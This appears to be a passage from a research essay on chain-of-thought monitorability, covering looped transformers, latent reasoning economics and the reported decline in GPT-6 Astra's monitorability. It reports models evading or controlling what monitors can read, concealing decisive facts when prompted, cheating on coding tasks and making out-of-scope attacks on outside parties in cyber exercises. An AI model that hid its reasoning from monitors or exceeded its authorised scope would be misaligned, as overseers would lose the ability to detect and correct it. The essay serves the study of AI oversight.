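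One reason may be that the model's internal state stops changing, so further loops do nothing. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that this eventually happens for the vast majority of tokens. Geiping and colleagues also saw it on many tokens, but on some harder ones the state kept circling instead of settling. Those tokens matter most for opaque reasoning, and nobody knows how many loops a much more capable model could use on them.

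Large models have mostly used few loops, as the table shows, but the number of loops is a poor guide to depth.

| Model | Parameters | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| Huginn, training average | 3.5 billion | 8 (4 repeat) | 32 | 132 |
| Fu and colleagues' deepest | 318 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
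| Ouro, larger version | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn, at 64 loops | 3.5 billion | 8 (4 repeat) | 64 | 260 |

With four loops, Ouro runs more layers than Huginn does with 32, because Ouro repeats a much longer stack. A frontier model with 100 layers could also become very deep without hundreds of loops. If it ran its middle 50 layers 20 times, each token would go through 1,050 layers, about ten times as many as before. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that 10 to 20 times GPT-4's depth might be enough for a model to fake its tool calls reliably, and 1,050 layers is within that range. So the more important uncertainty is whether a few dozen loops would work at frontier scale.

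Loopie's use of only two loops is weak evidence that developers wouldn't add more. Gao and colleagues chose two because pretraining was their main cost, and every extra loop multiplies that cost for every token of training text. They say more loops may be worthwhile where computation during use is cheap, or where a model can adjust the number to the difficulty of the task. A developer could pretrain with few loops and add more during later training. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) converted ordinary models that had already been trained into looped ones, although Nanbeige's developers got better results by training with loops from the start.

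*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* considers a very deep looped model much more likely than an equally deep ordinary one, if many loops turn out to be practical. An ordinary model has to run all its layers throughout pretraining, while a looped model might need its full depth only near the end. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro and got no significant improvement, partly because standard software for generating text quickly could not handle a number of loops that varies from token to token. They also suspect that such small models had little left to gain. A large company could probably solve the software problem, but the published experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning on hard tasks would teach a frontier model to make good use of dozens of loops.

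## What each path saves and costs developers

Looping a model's layers saves memory and sometimes computing time. A model that kept all its reasoning in internal states could save more, because it wouldn't have to write the reasoning out. Whether companies switch to such a design depends largely on whether the savings exceed the cost of training it. Companies don't have to make that comparison if reasoning becomes opaque gradually through scaling, because the change comes with improvements they already pay for.

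### How much a wider channel is worth

One argument for a switch is that reasoning in text carries little information from one pass of the model to the next. A token carries at most about 16.6 bits, while the hidden state behind it in a model as wide as GPT-3 holds nearly 12,000 times as much. Arike's essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this loss of information first among its six arguments for a switch, and also gives seven against. Arike adds that it would be strange if the best language for machines were one that people developed for speaking aloud.

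The comparison exaggerates the loss, partly because of attention and partly because bits are a poor measure of usefulness. In the toy sum, 72 follows from the problem, so strictly speaking the note "72" adds no information, but it saves the next pass four operations. The rest of the hidden state might save no more operations, however many bits it holds. A model can also pass on more results by writing more words, so text limits the speed at which it passes them on but not the total.

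The extra numbers could even do harm. *The case against continuous chain of thought* explains that every forward pass makes small errors, and in a list of thousands of numbers nothing separates the errors from the message. A model that feeds the list back to itself feeds back the errors too. If each pass enlarged an error by 1%, the error would be 2.7 times as large after 100 passes and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Choosing a token removes these errors. If the hidden state points roughly towards "72", the model writes exactly "72" and the next pass starts clean. The paper compares this to telephone relays. An analogue relay passes on the noise with the voice, while a digital relay identifies the signal it received and sends a fresh copy. Written mistakes are also easier to find, since the model can reread "72", recheck it and start again from there.

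Errors don't have to grow, though. The full-bandwidth transformer kept its hidden states stable over 1,000 steps, but it also writes a token at every step, which may help. Tokens also cause errors, for example by splitting numbers and names in awkward places. The argument that errors grow is strongest for very long chains of purely internal reasoning, which would also save the most text.

A developer might let a model carry more information from one pass to the next while keeping its reasoning in language. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* suggests that the model could write several English tokens of reasoning per pass instead of one. Five tokens would carry up to 83 bits, still far less than a hidden state. The author concedes that the proposal doesn't explain how a model could choose several good tokens at once.

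### Cheaper answers, and reasoning that is harder to copy

Latent reasoning also appeals to developers because it can lower running costs. Each token of written reasoning requires a forward pass, which the company pays for and the user waits for. Written reasoning can easily reach tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), whereas existing latent methods typically use about ten latent steps.

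The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender system that replaces about 2,840 written reasoning tokens per request with 10 latent ones, while keeping recommendations of comparable quality. But a recommender answers much the same kind of question every time, so its reasoning may compress far better than that of an agent working on an unfamiliar program.

The saving also can't exceed what a company now spends on written reasoning. Suppose an agent writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of code and messages for each task. Replacing the reasoning with 100 latent steps would cut passes from 10,000 to 2,100, or by 79%. If only half of the 10,000 tokens were reasoning, the same change would cut them by 49%.

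Latent steps don't necessarily remove the delay. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that Coconut's delay still grows with the number of steps, because it computes them one at a time. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) gives a model a fixed number of latent slots and refines them all together in a loop. It reports a much shorter reasoning phase than with either text or one-at-a-time latent steps. This method suits problems whose steps can be combined in parallel. For example, to check whether a route of 1,000 links connects two stations, a model that joins pairs of neighbouring stretches of track in parallel needs ten rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

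Developers can also make written reasoning cheaper. Kahn describes a technique called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of the tokens in between. The model can no longer look back at the discarded text, but a company could save a copy for its monitors. Each such saving reduces how much more developers would save by switching to opaque reasoning.

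Latent reasoning would also be harder for rivals to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy written reasoning. But a company can protect its written reasoning by hiding it from customers, and its own monitors can still read the hidden text. Pachocki says protection from copying was a secondary reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model. Switching to latent reasoning would therefore add protection only against outsiders who manage to extract the hidden text.

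### Why pretraining favours text

The main drawback of a design change is slower pretraining, because a model that needs the previous token's finished hidden state can't learn from a whole text in parallel. An ordinary transformer can process a 1,000-token passage in one pass, while this model needs 1,000 passes in sequence.

The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but it takes far longer. Chips work efficiently when they apply the same parameters to many tokens at once, and processing a single token leaves most of their capacity idle. A developer can fill that capacity by training on thousands of passages side by side, but must still process each passage one token at a time. If a developer divides 10 trillion tokens into batches of 5,000 passages with 1,000 tokens each, there are 2 million batches, and each needs 1,000 sequential passes. At a hundredth of a second per pass, each batch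 takes at least 10 seconds, so the forward passes alone would take at least 231 days.

Bigger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns little from the extra passages. Arike notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because companies want to use the latest chips and methods. A model with a slower design would therefore have to train on less text.

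Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer both reduced this cost by adding feedback to a model already trained on text in the usual way. A company could do the same with a much larger model.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The ordinary transformer loses much of its advantage in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its own attempts at each task. A 1,000-token attempt takes 1,000 sequential passes with or without latent reasoning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generating attempts took from about 70% to over 90% of the time in each training step. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter answers, generation took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model wrote long chains of thought. Fewer reasoning steps would therefore speed up training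 as well as make answers cheaper.

The size of this benefit depends on how much of a company's training budget goes to reinforcement learning. Leading companies used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training, according to Arike, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply equal spending on the two. The coding company Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining its base model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Cursor says that additional training and reinforcement learning together used 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a model pretrained by Moonshot, so a company that trains from scratch may divide its budget quite differently.

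Pretraining still matters to such companies. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months OpenAI improved its models through post-training alone, but it has since fixed its pretraining problems and can now improve its models through pretraining too.

Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time for the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, 25% and 12.5%, the same calculation takes twice as long in reinforcement learning.

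A made-up example shows how the split in spending between pretraining and reinforcement learning affects the decision. Suppose latent reasoning makes pretraining five times as expensive and reinforcement learning 30% cheaper. The table shows how total training cost changes if a company uses latent reasoning throughout training or adds it only after pretraining.

| Spending on pretraining compared with reinforcement learning | Latent design throughout | Latent design added after pretraining |
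|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | +396% | −0.3% |
| 1 to 1 | +185% | −15% |
| 1 to 9 | +13% | −27% |

Using the latent design throughout training costs more even when reinforcement learning takes nine tenths of the budget. So the growth of reinforcement learning mainly strengthens the case for converting a model after pretraining. The table leaves out the cost of conversion, which could be large.

Training a model to use its hidden states well is another major difficulty. When an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning can make the tokens in it more likely. Developers have no equally simple way to adjust hidden states, because the model doesn't choose them from a list. They normally have to use backpropagation, which can adjust the state at step 1 to improve the answer at step 1,000 but requires storing intermediate results for every step in between. The training signal may also fade or grow out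 of control over that many steps. Multiplying it by 0.9 at each step would leave less than 0.003% of it after 100 steps, while multiplying it by 1.1 would make it almost 14,000 times as large.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) says this process limits how many latent steps developers can use in practice. Geiping and colleagues made the process less demanding in their looped model by sending the signal back through only the last few loops. That shortcut wouldn't teach a model to store something at step 1 that it will need at step 1,000. A developer could instead have the model try random variations of its hidden states and reinforce the ones that work. But *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) warns that such simple exploration is unstable and often reaches meaningless states, because there are so many possible directions to try.

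The extra time spent on learning could cancel the time saved on shorter attempts. Suppose a training step takes 100 seconds, with 80 for generating attempts and 20 for learning from them. If latent reasoning cut generating to 40 seconds but increased learning to more than 60, three times its original length, the whole step would take longer than before.

### What companies would lose without readable text

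Written reasoning is useful to companies for reasons other than safety. Arike points out that customers can read it to learn why a model ignored an instruction, and then improve the prompt. Developers use it to find faults and to build filters against misuse. OpenAI also uses it as training material in some of its safety training. Researchers can see where a model's reasoning goes wrong and design training to correct it, so losing the text could slow the progress that a switch is meant to bring.

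Text also lets different systems work together. A coding agent from one company, a checking agent from another and the person who approves the change can all read English, whereas a model normally needs training to use another model's hidden states. Written notes also remain useful when a company replaces its model every few months, because the new model can read them but might not be able to interpret its predecessor's stored hidden states. These advantages matter most where agents communicate or save what they have learned. They are a weaker reason to keep an agent's private reasoning in text, and a company could combine latent reasoning with written messages.

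Arike's other arguments are less decisive. Some people report having no inner monologue, which suggests that hard thinking doesn't always need words, but many people find it useful to write their thoughts down. In principle, a model that can use both hidden states and text can do anything a text-only model can, and it may be easier to train good reasoning into the parameters than to train a model to write the steps that lead to it. But pretraining gives reasoning in words a head start that reasoning in hidden states lacks. Researchers have also known for about 30 years that long chains of feedback are hard to train, so if there were an easy solution, they would probably have adopted it by now.

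Arike reaches no confident conclusion about which side wins, but doubts that companies would keep using readable reasoning for long if latent reasoning made models much more capable.

### Silent ability at no extra cost

Scaling drift requires none of this redesign. Companies already improve pretraining because customers want models that know more and make fewer mistakes, so no one has to propose or fund silent reasoning.

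It may even lower running costs. Suppose a new model costs twice as much per token but solves a problem in 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Each answer then costs 60% less. Customers would welcome the lower price and shorter wait, but they couldn't tell from the product whether the model had found a shorter solution or was doing more of the work without writing it out.

Pachocki expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". For a company that relies on monitoring, a model that drifts into silent reasoning could therefore be cheaper to run but take longer to approve for release. A competitor that demanded less evidence of safety would avoid much of that delay.

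### The price of staying readable

To resist scaling drift, a company could use a smaller model and let it reason in writing for longer. OpenAI researchers tested this option in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the study by Guan, Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes its 13 evaluations, which covered 24 test environments and fell into three types:

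- Intervention tests change something, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve, and check whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

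The main score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and final answers. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, although much larger runs might still reduce it.

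To test the effect of size, the researchers trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, making the models with more compute deeper and wider. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared combinations of model and effort that had equal average scores on three standard tests. In general, a small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

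The small model needs more compute to reach the same result, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and needs 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units in total. A small model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 units. The company would use 60% more compute to get an equally good answer that is easier to monitor.

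The developer could also spend the 16,000 units on the large model, which could then write 1,600 tokens and might do slightly better. OpenAI also made this comparison and found that the small model was slightly less capable but much easier to monitor.

The result is encouraging but limited, because the researchers trained only one model of each size and the medium one didn't fit the trend well. They also left out the longer wait for an answer, which can matter as much to a customer as the price. The approach works only when a smaller model can do the task at all. For the hardest work a company sells, perhaps no smaller model can match its largest one, however long it reasons.

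A critique with nearly the same title, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, objects that only the outcome-property tests focus on detecting harmful actions. A high overall score may therefore be weak evidence that a monitor would catch sabotage.

Some other ways of keeping models readable might cost less. The OpenAI researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new chains of thought. This helped most when a model had initially reasoned only briefly. A company would pay for the follow-up only when it wanted a closer look. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training can encourage models to keep information about their output in the chain of thought. The training substantially restored monitorability in test models that had lost it, for example because they had learned to compress their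 reasoning. Neither result shows that a model would write out a plan it could complete silently and had a reason to hide.

Reading the chains of thought costs money too. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses 20% of compute to monitor its own systems, but doesn't explain what that figure includes.

### What competition does to restraint

Before a developer switches to a new design, researchers have to propose it, managers have to give them chips to test it, and somebody has to approve a large training run. Any of them could say no, but the developer would then give up whatever the design would have saved. Redwood Research notes that developers lose less by stopping early in development. It wants companies to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when they develop new architectures.

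Nobody yet knows how much a company would give up by refusing to use latent reasoning. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes an informal poll of technical AI safety specialists, who estimated how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI matches people across most kinds of work. The median estimate was tenfold, but answers varied enormously. The author guesses that latent reasoning will probably win out if the advantage is more than about threefold.

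Those numbers are hard to reach through shorter reasoning alone. Even if latent reasoning cost nothing, written reasoning would have to account for two thirds of a model's running costs to allow a threefold saving, and 90% to allow a tenfold saving. Abstract chain of thought cut the number of tokens nearly twelvefold, but the model it was compared with had its stronger thinking mode switched off. For a larger advantage, latent reasoning would probably also have to be better than written reasoning, which the published experiments haven't shown at frontier scale.

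A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable pays the full cost of a safety benefit that everyone shares. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem. It considers voluntary agreements, national policies and international agreements, and argues that the choice depends on how the cost to developers compares with the benefit to society. A company might accept 5% higher costs just to keep its models easy to debug. If readable reasoning tripled costs, a rival that gave it up could charge a third of the price, and a voluntary agreement would probably not survive.

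Companies can feel pressure from fear of rivals before anyone has demonstrated such savings. After the first reports about GPT-6 Astra's design, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. TNW notes that the 2025 paper Pachocki co-signed recommended that developers weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

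Companies would find it harder to agree on limits to scaling drift than on a ban on a particular design. They could promise not to build models that feed hidden states from one token to the next, and inspectors could check the design. To stop drift, they would have to limit how much a model can work out silently, an ability that comes largely from the same pretraining that makes the model useful. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that companies publish monitorability tests and avoid training chains of thought to look nice. Those norms could help keep the written reasoning faithful, but they wouldn't stop models from doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

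Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold off on further scaling, alone if necessary, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until companies share safety standards. Stopping scaling would be a much larger sacrifice than rejecting one architecture. A company could reject latent reasoning and still improve its models in every other way, but if it stopped scaling, it would fall behind on most of what its customers pay for unless its rivals stopped too.

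## GPT-6 Astra and the causes of its lower monitorability

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reportedly loops some of its layers, and it came out while OpenAI's pretraining was improving sharply, so either a design change or ordinary scaling could have made it harder to monitor. People inside and outside OpenAI have argued about the cause since the week of the release.

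### The dispute over recurrent depth

At the start of that week, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI safety standards nonprofit, replied that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Wildeford told Kahn that the decision was "potentially reckless".

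Many critics were less worried about Astra than about the models that might follow it. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of TechCrunch's coverage, says that Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the amount of recurrence and so end monitorability altogether. It adds that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was most afraid of a scaled-up version that hid all or nearly all of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo's fear that other companies would go further had some basis, since the same coverage said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. The news also partly vindicated the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says that critics had accused them of misleading readers by writing about "neuralese recurrence" at all.

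Pachocki and several colleagues replied that The Information had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed the story, but the dispute was mainly about looping's effect on transparency, since saying that it had limited looping implies that OpenAI used it. OpenAI accepted that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and said this was unintentional.

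A looped model still writes a chain of thought, though how much less it needs to write is an open question. Some of the alarm came from confusing this design with Coconut, which in its silent mode writes only the final answer in natural language. Kahn's article, for example, describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI published Astra's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, on the day of the release. The standard tests showed that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, even when nobody had given the model a reason to hide anything. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card at length, attributes much of this to Astra writing fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less to read. On some of the tests, though, monitors did about as well with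 Astra as with Sol.

Monitorability fell further when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from such tests and don't show the model evading its monitors in ordinary use. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, added that the company's own monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning and still worked reliably.

OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. The company infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is too optimistic, because a model could use its chain of thought for the innocent parts of a harmful task and do the harmful parts without writing them down.

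Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The control test gives a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while it thinks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 such tasks. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Safety researchers want the score to be low because a model that can't follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning probably can't alter that reasoning to mislead a monitor.

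Most of the alignment results improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI says Astra is also better at respecting security boundaries and keeping to what users have authorised. But the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra made out-of-scope attacks on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These attacks became much rarer when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

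The fall in monitorability makes Astra's good alignment results harder to interpret. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that several of the card's alignment findings rely on reading the chain of thought. If the two models misbehaved equally often, but a monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would be flagged half as often. A gap that large is unlikely when the monitor also sees the model's actions, but a smaller one could account for part of Astra's measured improvement.

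### Four possible causes

Looping and better pretraining could both have let the model leave out written reasoning that an earlier model would have needed.

Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could instead have changed what the model does with the text it does write. Reinforcement learning tasks come with instructions, which a model may learn to apply to its reasoning as well as its answers. Training data written by earlier models might include many examples of machine reasoning, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that recent training data also contains many accounts of AI companies reading that reasoning. A new model trained on this data could learn to treat its chain of thought as another kind of document that others will read and whose style it can adjust.

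Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check.

| Cause | Main effect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | More reasoning without written steps | Looped models reason better without writing than ordinary models that predict text equally well |
| Better pretraining | More reasoning without written steps | Silent ability rises wherever perplexity falls, at every company and with or without loops |
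| Reinforcement learning | More control over the chain of thought | Control rises between early and late versions of a model in the same training run |
| Model-written data | More control over the chain of thought | Models trained on more of this data have more control, even with identical reinforcement learning |

The scaling drift and design switch forecasts both concern reasoning without written steps, so neither covers the lower half of the table. A model could gain control over its chain of thought without being able to do more reasoning outside it.

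### OpenAI's study of November 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines all four causes. Pachocki helped supervise the work, which came out on 10 November. Inc. Russia reports that it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used two indirect measures of monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought.

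The time-horizon formula gives a rough estimate of how a rise in no-CoT ability affects monitoring. Using the UK AI Security Institute's maths horizons of 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, and b = 0.5 as in the earlier example, the formula predicts that Sol would solve about 38% of ten-minute problems without written working, and Astra about 64%. The share that requires written working would fall from about 62% to 36%.

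The study found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining alone) and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but concludes from them together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

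OpenAI changed its emphasis by naming architecture as a cause. In September, Pachocki had said that monitoring would get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Korbak had attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. These statements are consistent with the study, because a change of architecture can help silent reasoning in general and still explain little of Astra's decline. But the study supports the critics' basic claim that an AI company's choice of architecture can affect how much its models need to write.

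Korbak led the 2025 paper that argued for protecting readable reasoning, so he seems an unlikely person to play down the danger. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the three had been raising concerns about whether AI systems would remain legible to the people who build and use them. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

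### Why better prediction means more silent reasoning

In pretraining, a model gets one forward pass to predict each token and can't write notes first. If a web page gives the toy sum from earlier and then prints 41 with no working, only a model that can get from 7 to 41 in a single pass will predict the answer well. Training a model to lower perplexity therefore directly rewards calculation without written steps, along with everything else that helps to predict text.

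In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's figures for the first time. They are log-perplexities, which average how surprised the model is by each token:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that was always certain and right would score zero. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they can be converted into a typical probability for the right token.

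| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Expected next: new abilities that nobody can yet name |

These small differences compound over a passage. A model at 0.76 gives 100 tokens of the right text a probability about 3 million times higher than a model at 0.91 does. Pachocki expects that in the next range, today's main methods of checking alignment will decline further and models will recognise tests more often.

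The link with silent reasoning also appears in the finished models that companies release. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post of 5 December, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post adds that architectural improvements, such as Astra's reported looping, can raise this ability further. It asks all frontier companies to publish the relationship between perplexity and this ability for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

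This correlation can mislead, because perplexity fell over the same years in which models improved in most other ways. OpenAI's own models suggest that perplexity is not the whole explanation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, the general trend of one doubling every 373 days would have made the no-CoT horizon six or seven times longer. The trend is fitted to 14 models and might not describe those years. If it does, something besides perplexity was improving silent reasoning, and the most likely cause is later stages of training.

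The flat stretch could also be partly an illusion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens hold more information and are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and three years of real progress could have only offset that increase. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little suitable test data. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so they are weaker evidence of how well the models predict other kinds of text.

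Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the steep progress of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only a little to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. The timing fits the pretraining and looping explanations equally well. Silent reasoning jumped just after pretraining began to improve again, and it did so in the same model that introduced the new design.

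### How much looping could explain

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress can't account for all of the fall in monitorability. It estimates that a model with Astra's overall abilities should have had a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on the institute's maths test. The measured horizon was 30.9 minutes, 3.4 to 6.2 times as long. The commentary calls the unexplained part "dark matter".

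The effect of looping could be large enough to fill that gap. Among open models, each 1.3-fold increase in layers was associated with a doubling of the horizon. If loops worked as well as extra layers, 60% more depth would make the horizon about 3.5 times as long, and twice the depth would make it about 6.2 times as long. A company could get either increase in depth by running part of a model two or three times. But these estimates are probably too high, because the deeper open models were usually bigger in other ways too.

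The gap may also be much smaller than it looks, because contamination may have inflated the maths score. The lowest estimates from the wider set of no-CoT benchmarks, 8 or 9 minutes, roughly match the commentary's forecast from general progress alone, though those benchmarks cover different tasks. Looping could therefore account for anywhere from none of the jump to most of it, depending on which estimate is right.

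Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. It adds that even doubling a model's depth through looping would add as much depth as years of ordinary scaling. OpenAI's assurance that it uses looping only to a limited extent therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in depth.

Experiments on small models give some support to both sides. In Google's comparison of looped and ordinary models, the looped models did better at simple reasoning than expected from their perplexity, as the looping explanation predicts.

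*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested monitoring directly. Each problem contained a fact that decided the answer, and the prompt encouraged the model to conceal it. A monitor then checked whether the chain of thought disclosed that the model had used the fact. When the researchers ran the smaller Ouro reasoning model with eight loops instead of four, the disclosure rate fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Other subjects showed weaker or different effects.

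However, Ouro's abilities deteriorate beyond the four loops it was trained with, which may explain some of the fall in monitorability. The researchers checked for this and concluded that harder tasks, fewer correct answers and shorter text did not fully explain the fall. They also found that looped models were not substantially harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or similar depth. That result favours the view that monitorability depends on depth, however a developer adds it. It also means that a company that added ordinary layers instead of loops could lose about as much monitorability.

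The evidence doesn't show whether a design change or gradual scaling made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. The OpenAI study, the perplexity data and the older no-CoT trend all suggest that better pretraining can have this effect without any design change. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the jump between Sol and Astra came from pretraining, because OpenAI apparently introduced looping at the same time. The clearest test would be to train two versions of one model on the same data, with and without loops, until they reached the same perplexity, and then compare how well they reason without a written chain of thought. Only a frontier company could afford to run this test at Astra's size.

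Even if looping is the main cause, Astra would be a poor example of the switch in *AI 2027*. Its chain of thought is still legible, it still fails at long tasks when it can't write, and OpenAI found that a full monitor always noticed when the model worked on a hidden maths problem. Astra would be better evidence that a design change can make reasoning opaque gradually.

### Why control over the chain of thought rose

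In March 2026, six months before Astra, OpenAI published a study of whether reasoning models could reshape their chains of thought when they knew they were being monitored. Mostly they couldn't, which OpenAI presented as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports control scores from 0.1% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. The same models obeyed similar instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. In one test, GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, noted the slip in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

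Astra's 60.9% is therefore about as high as earlier models scored on their final answers. The rise is real but hard to measure precisely, because longer chains of thought are harder to control, which lowers the score. OpenAI's reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking was for chains of 10,000 characters, probably more than twice as long as those behind Astra's figure. The comparison with Sol and GPT-5.5 is fairer because it used chains of equal length, though it could understate the change, since Astra does more work in fewer tokens.

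The March study suggests that reinforcement learning is an unlikely cause. It found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut control by more than a factor of ten, and that larger open models had more control than smaller ones. However, the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra's control rose during training, and infers that OpenAI is accidentally teaching Astra this control.

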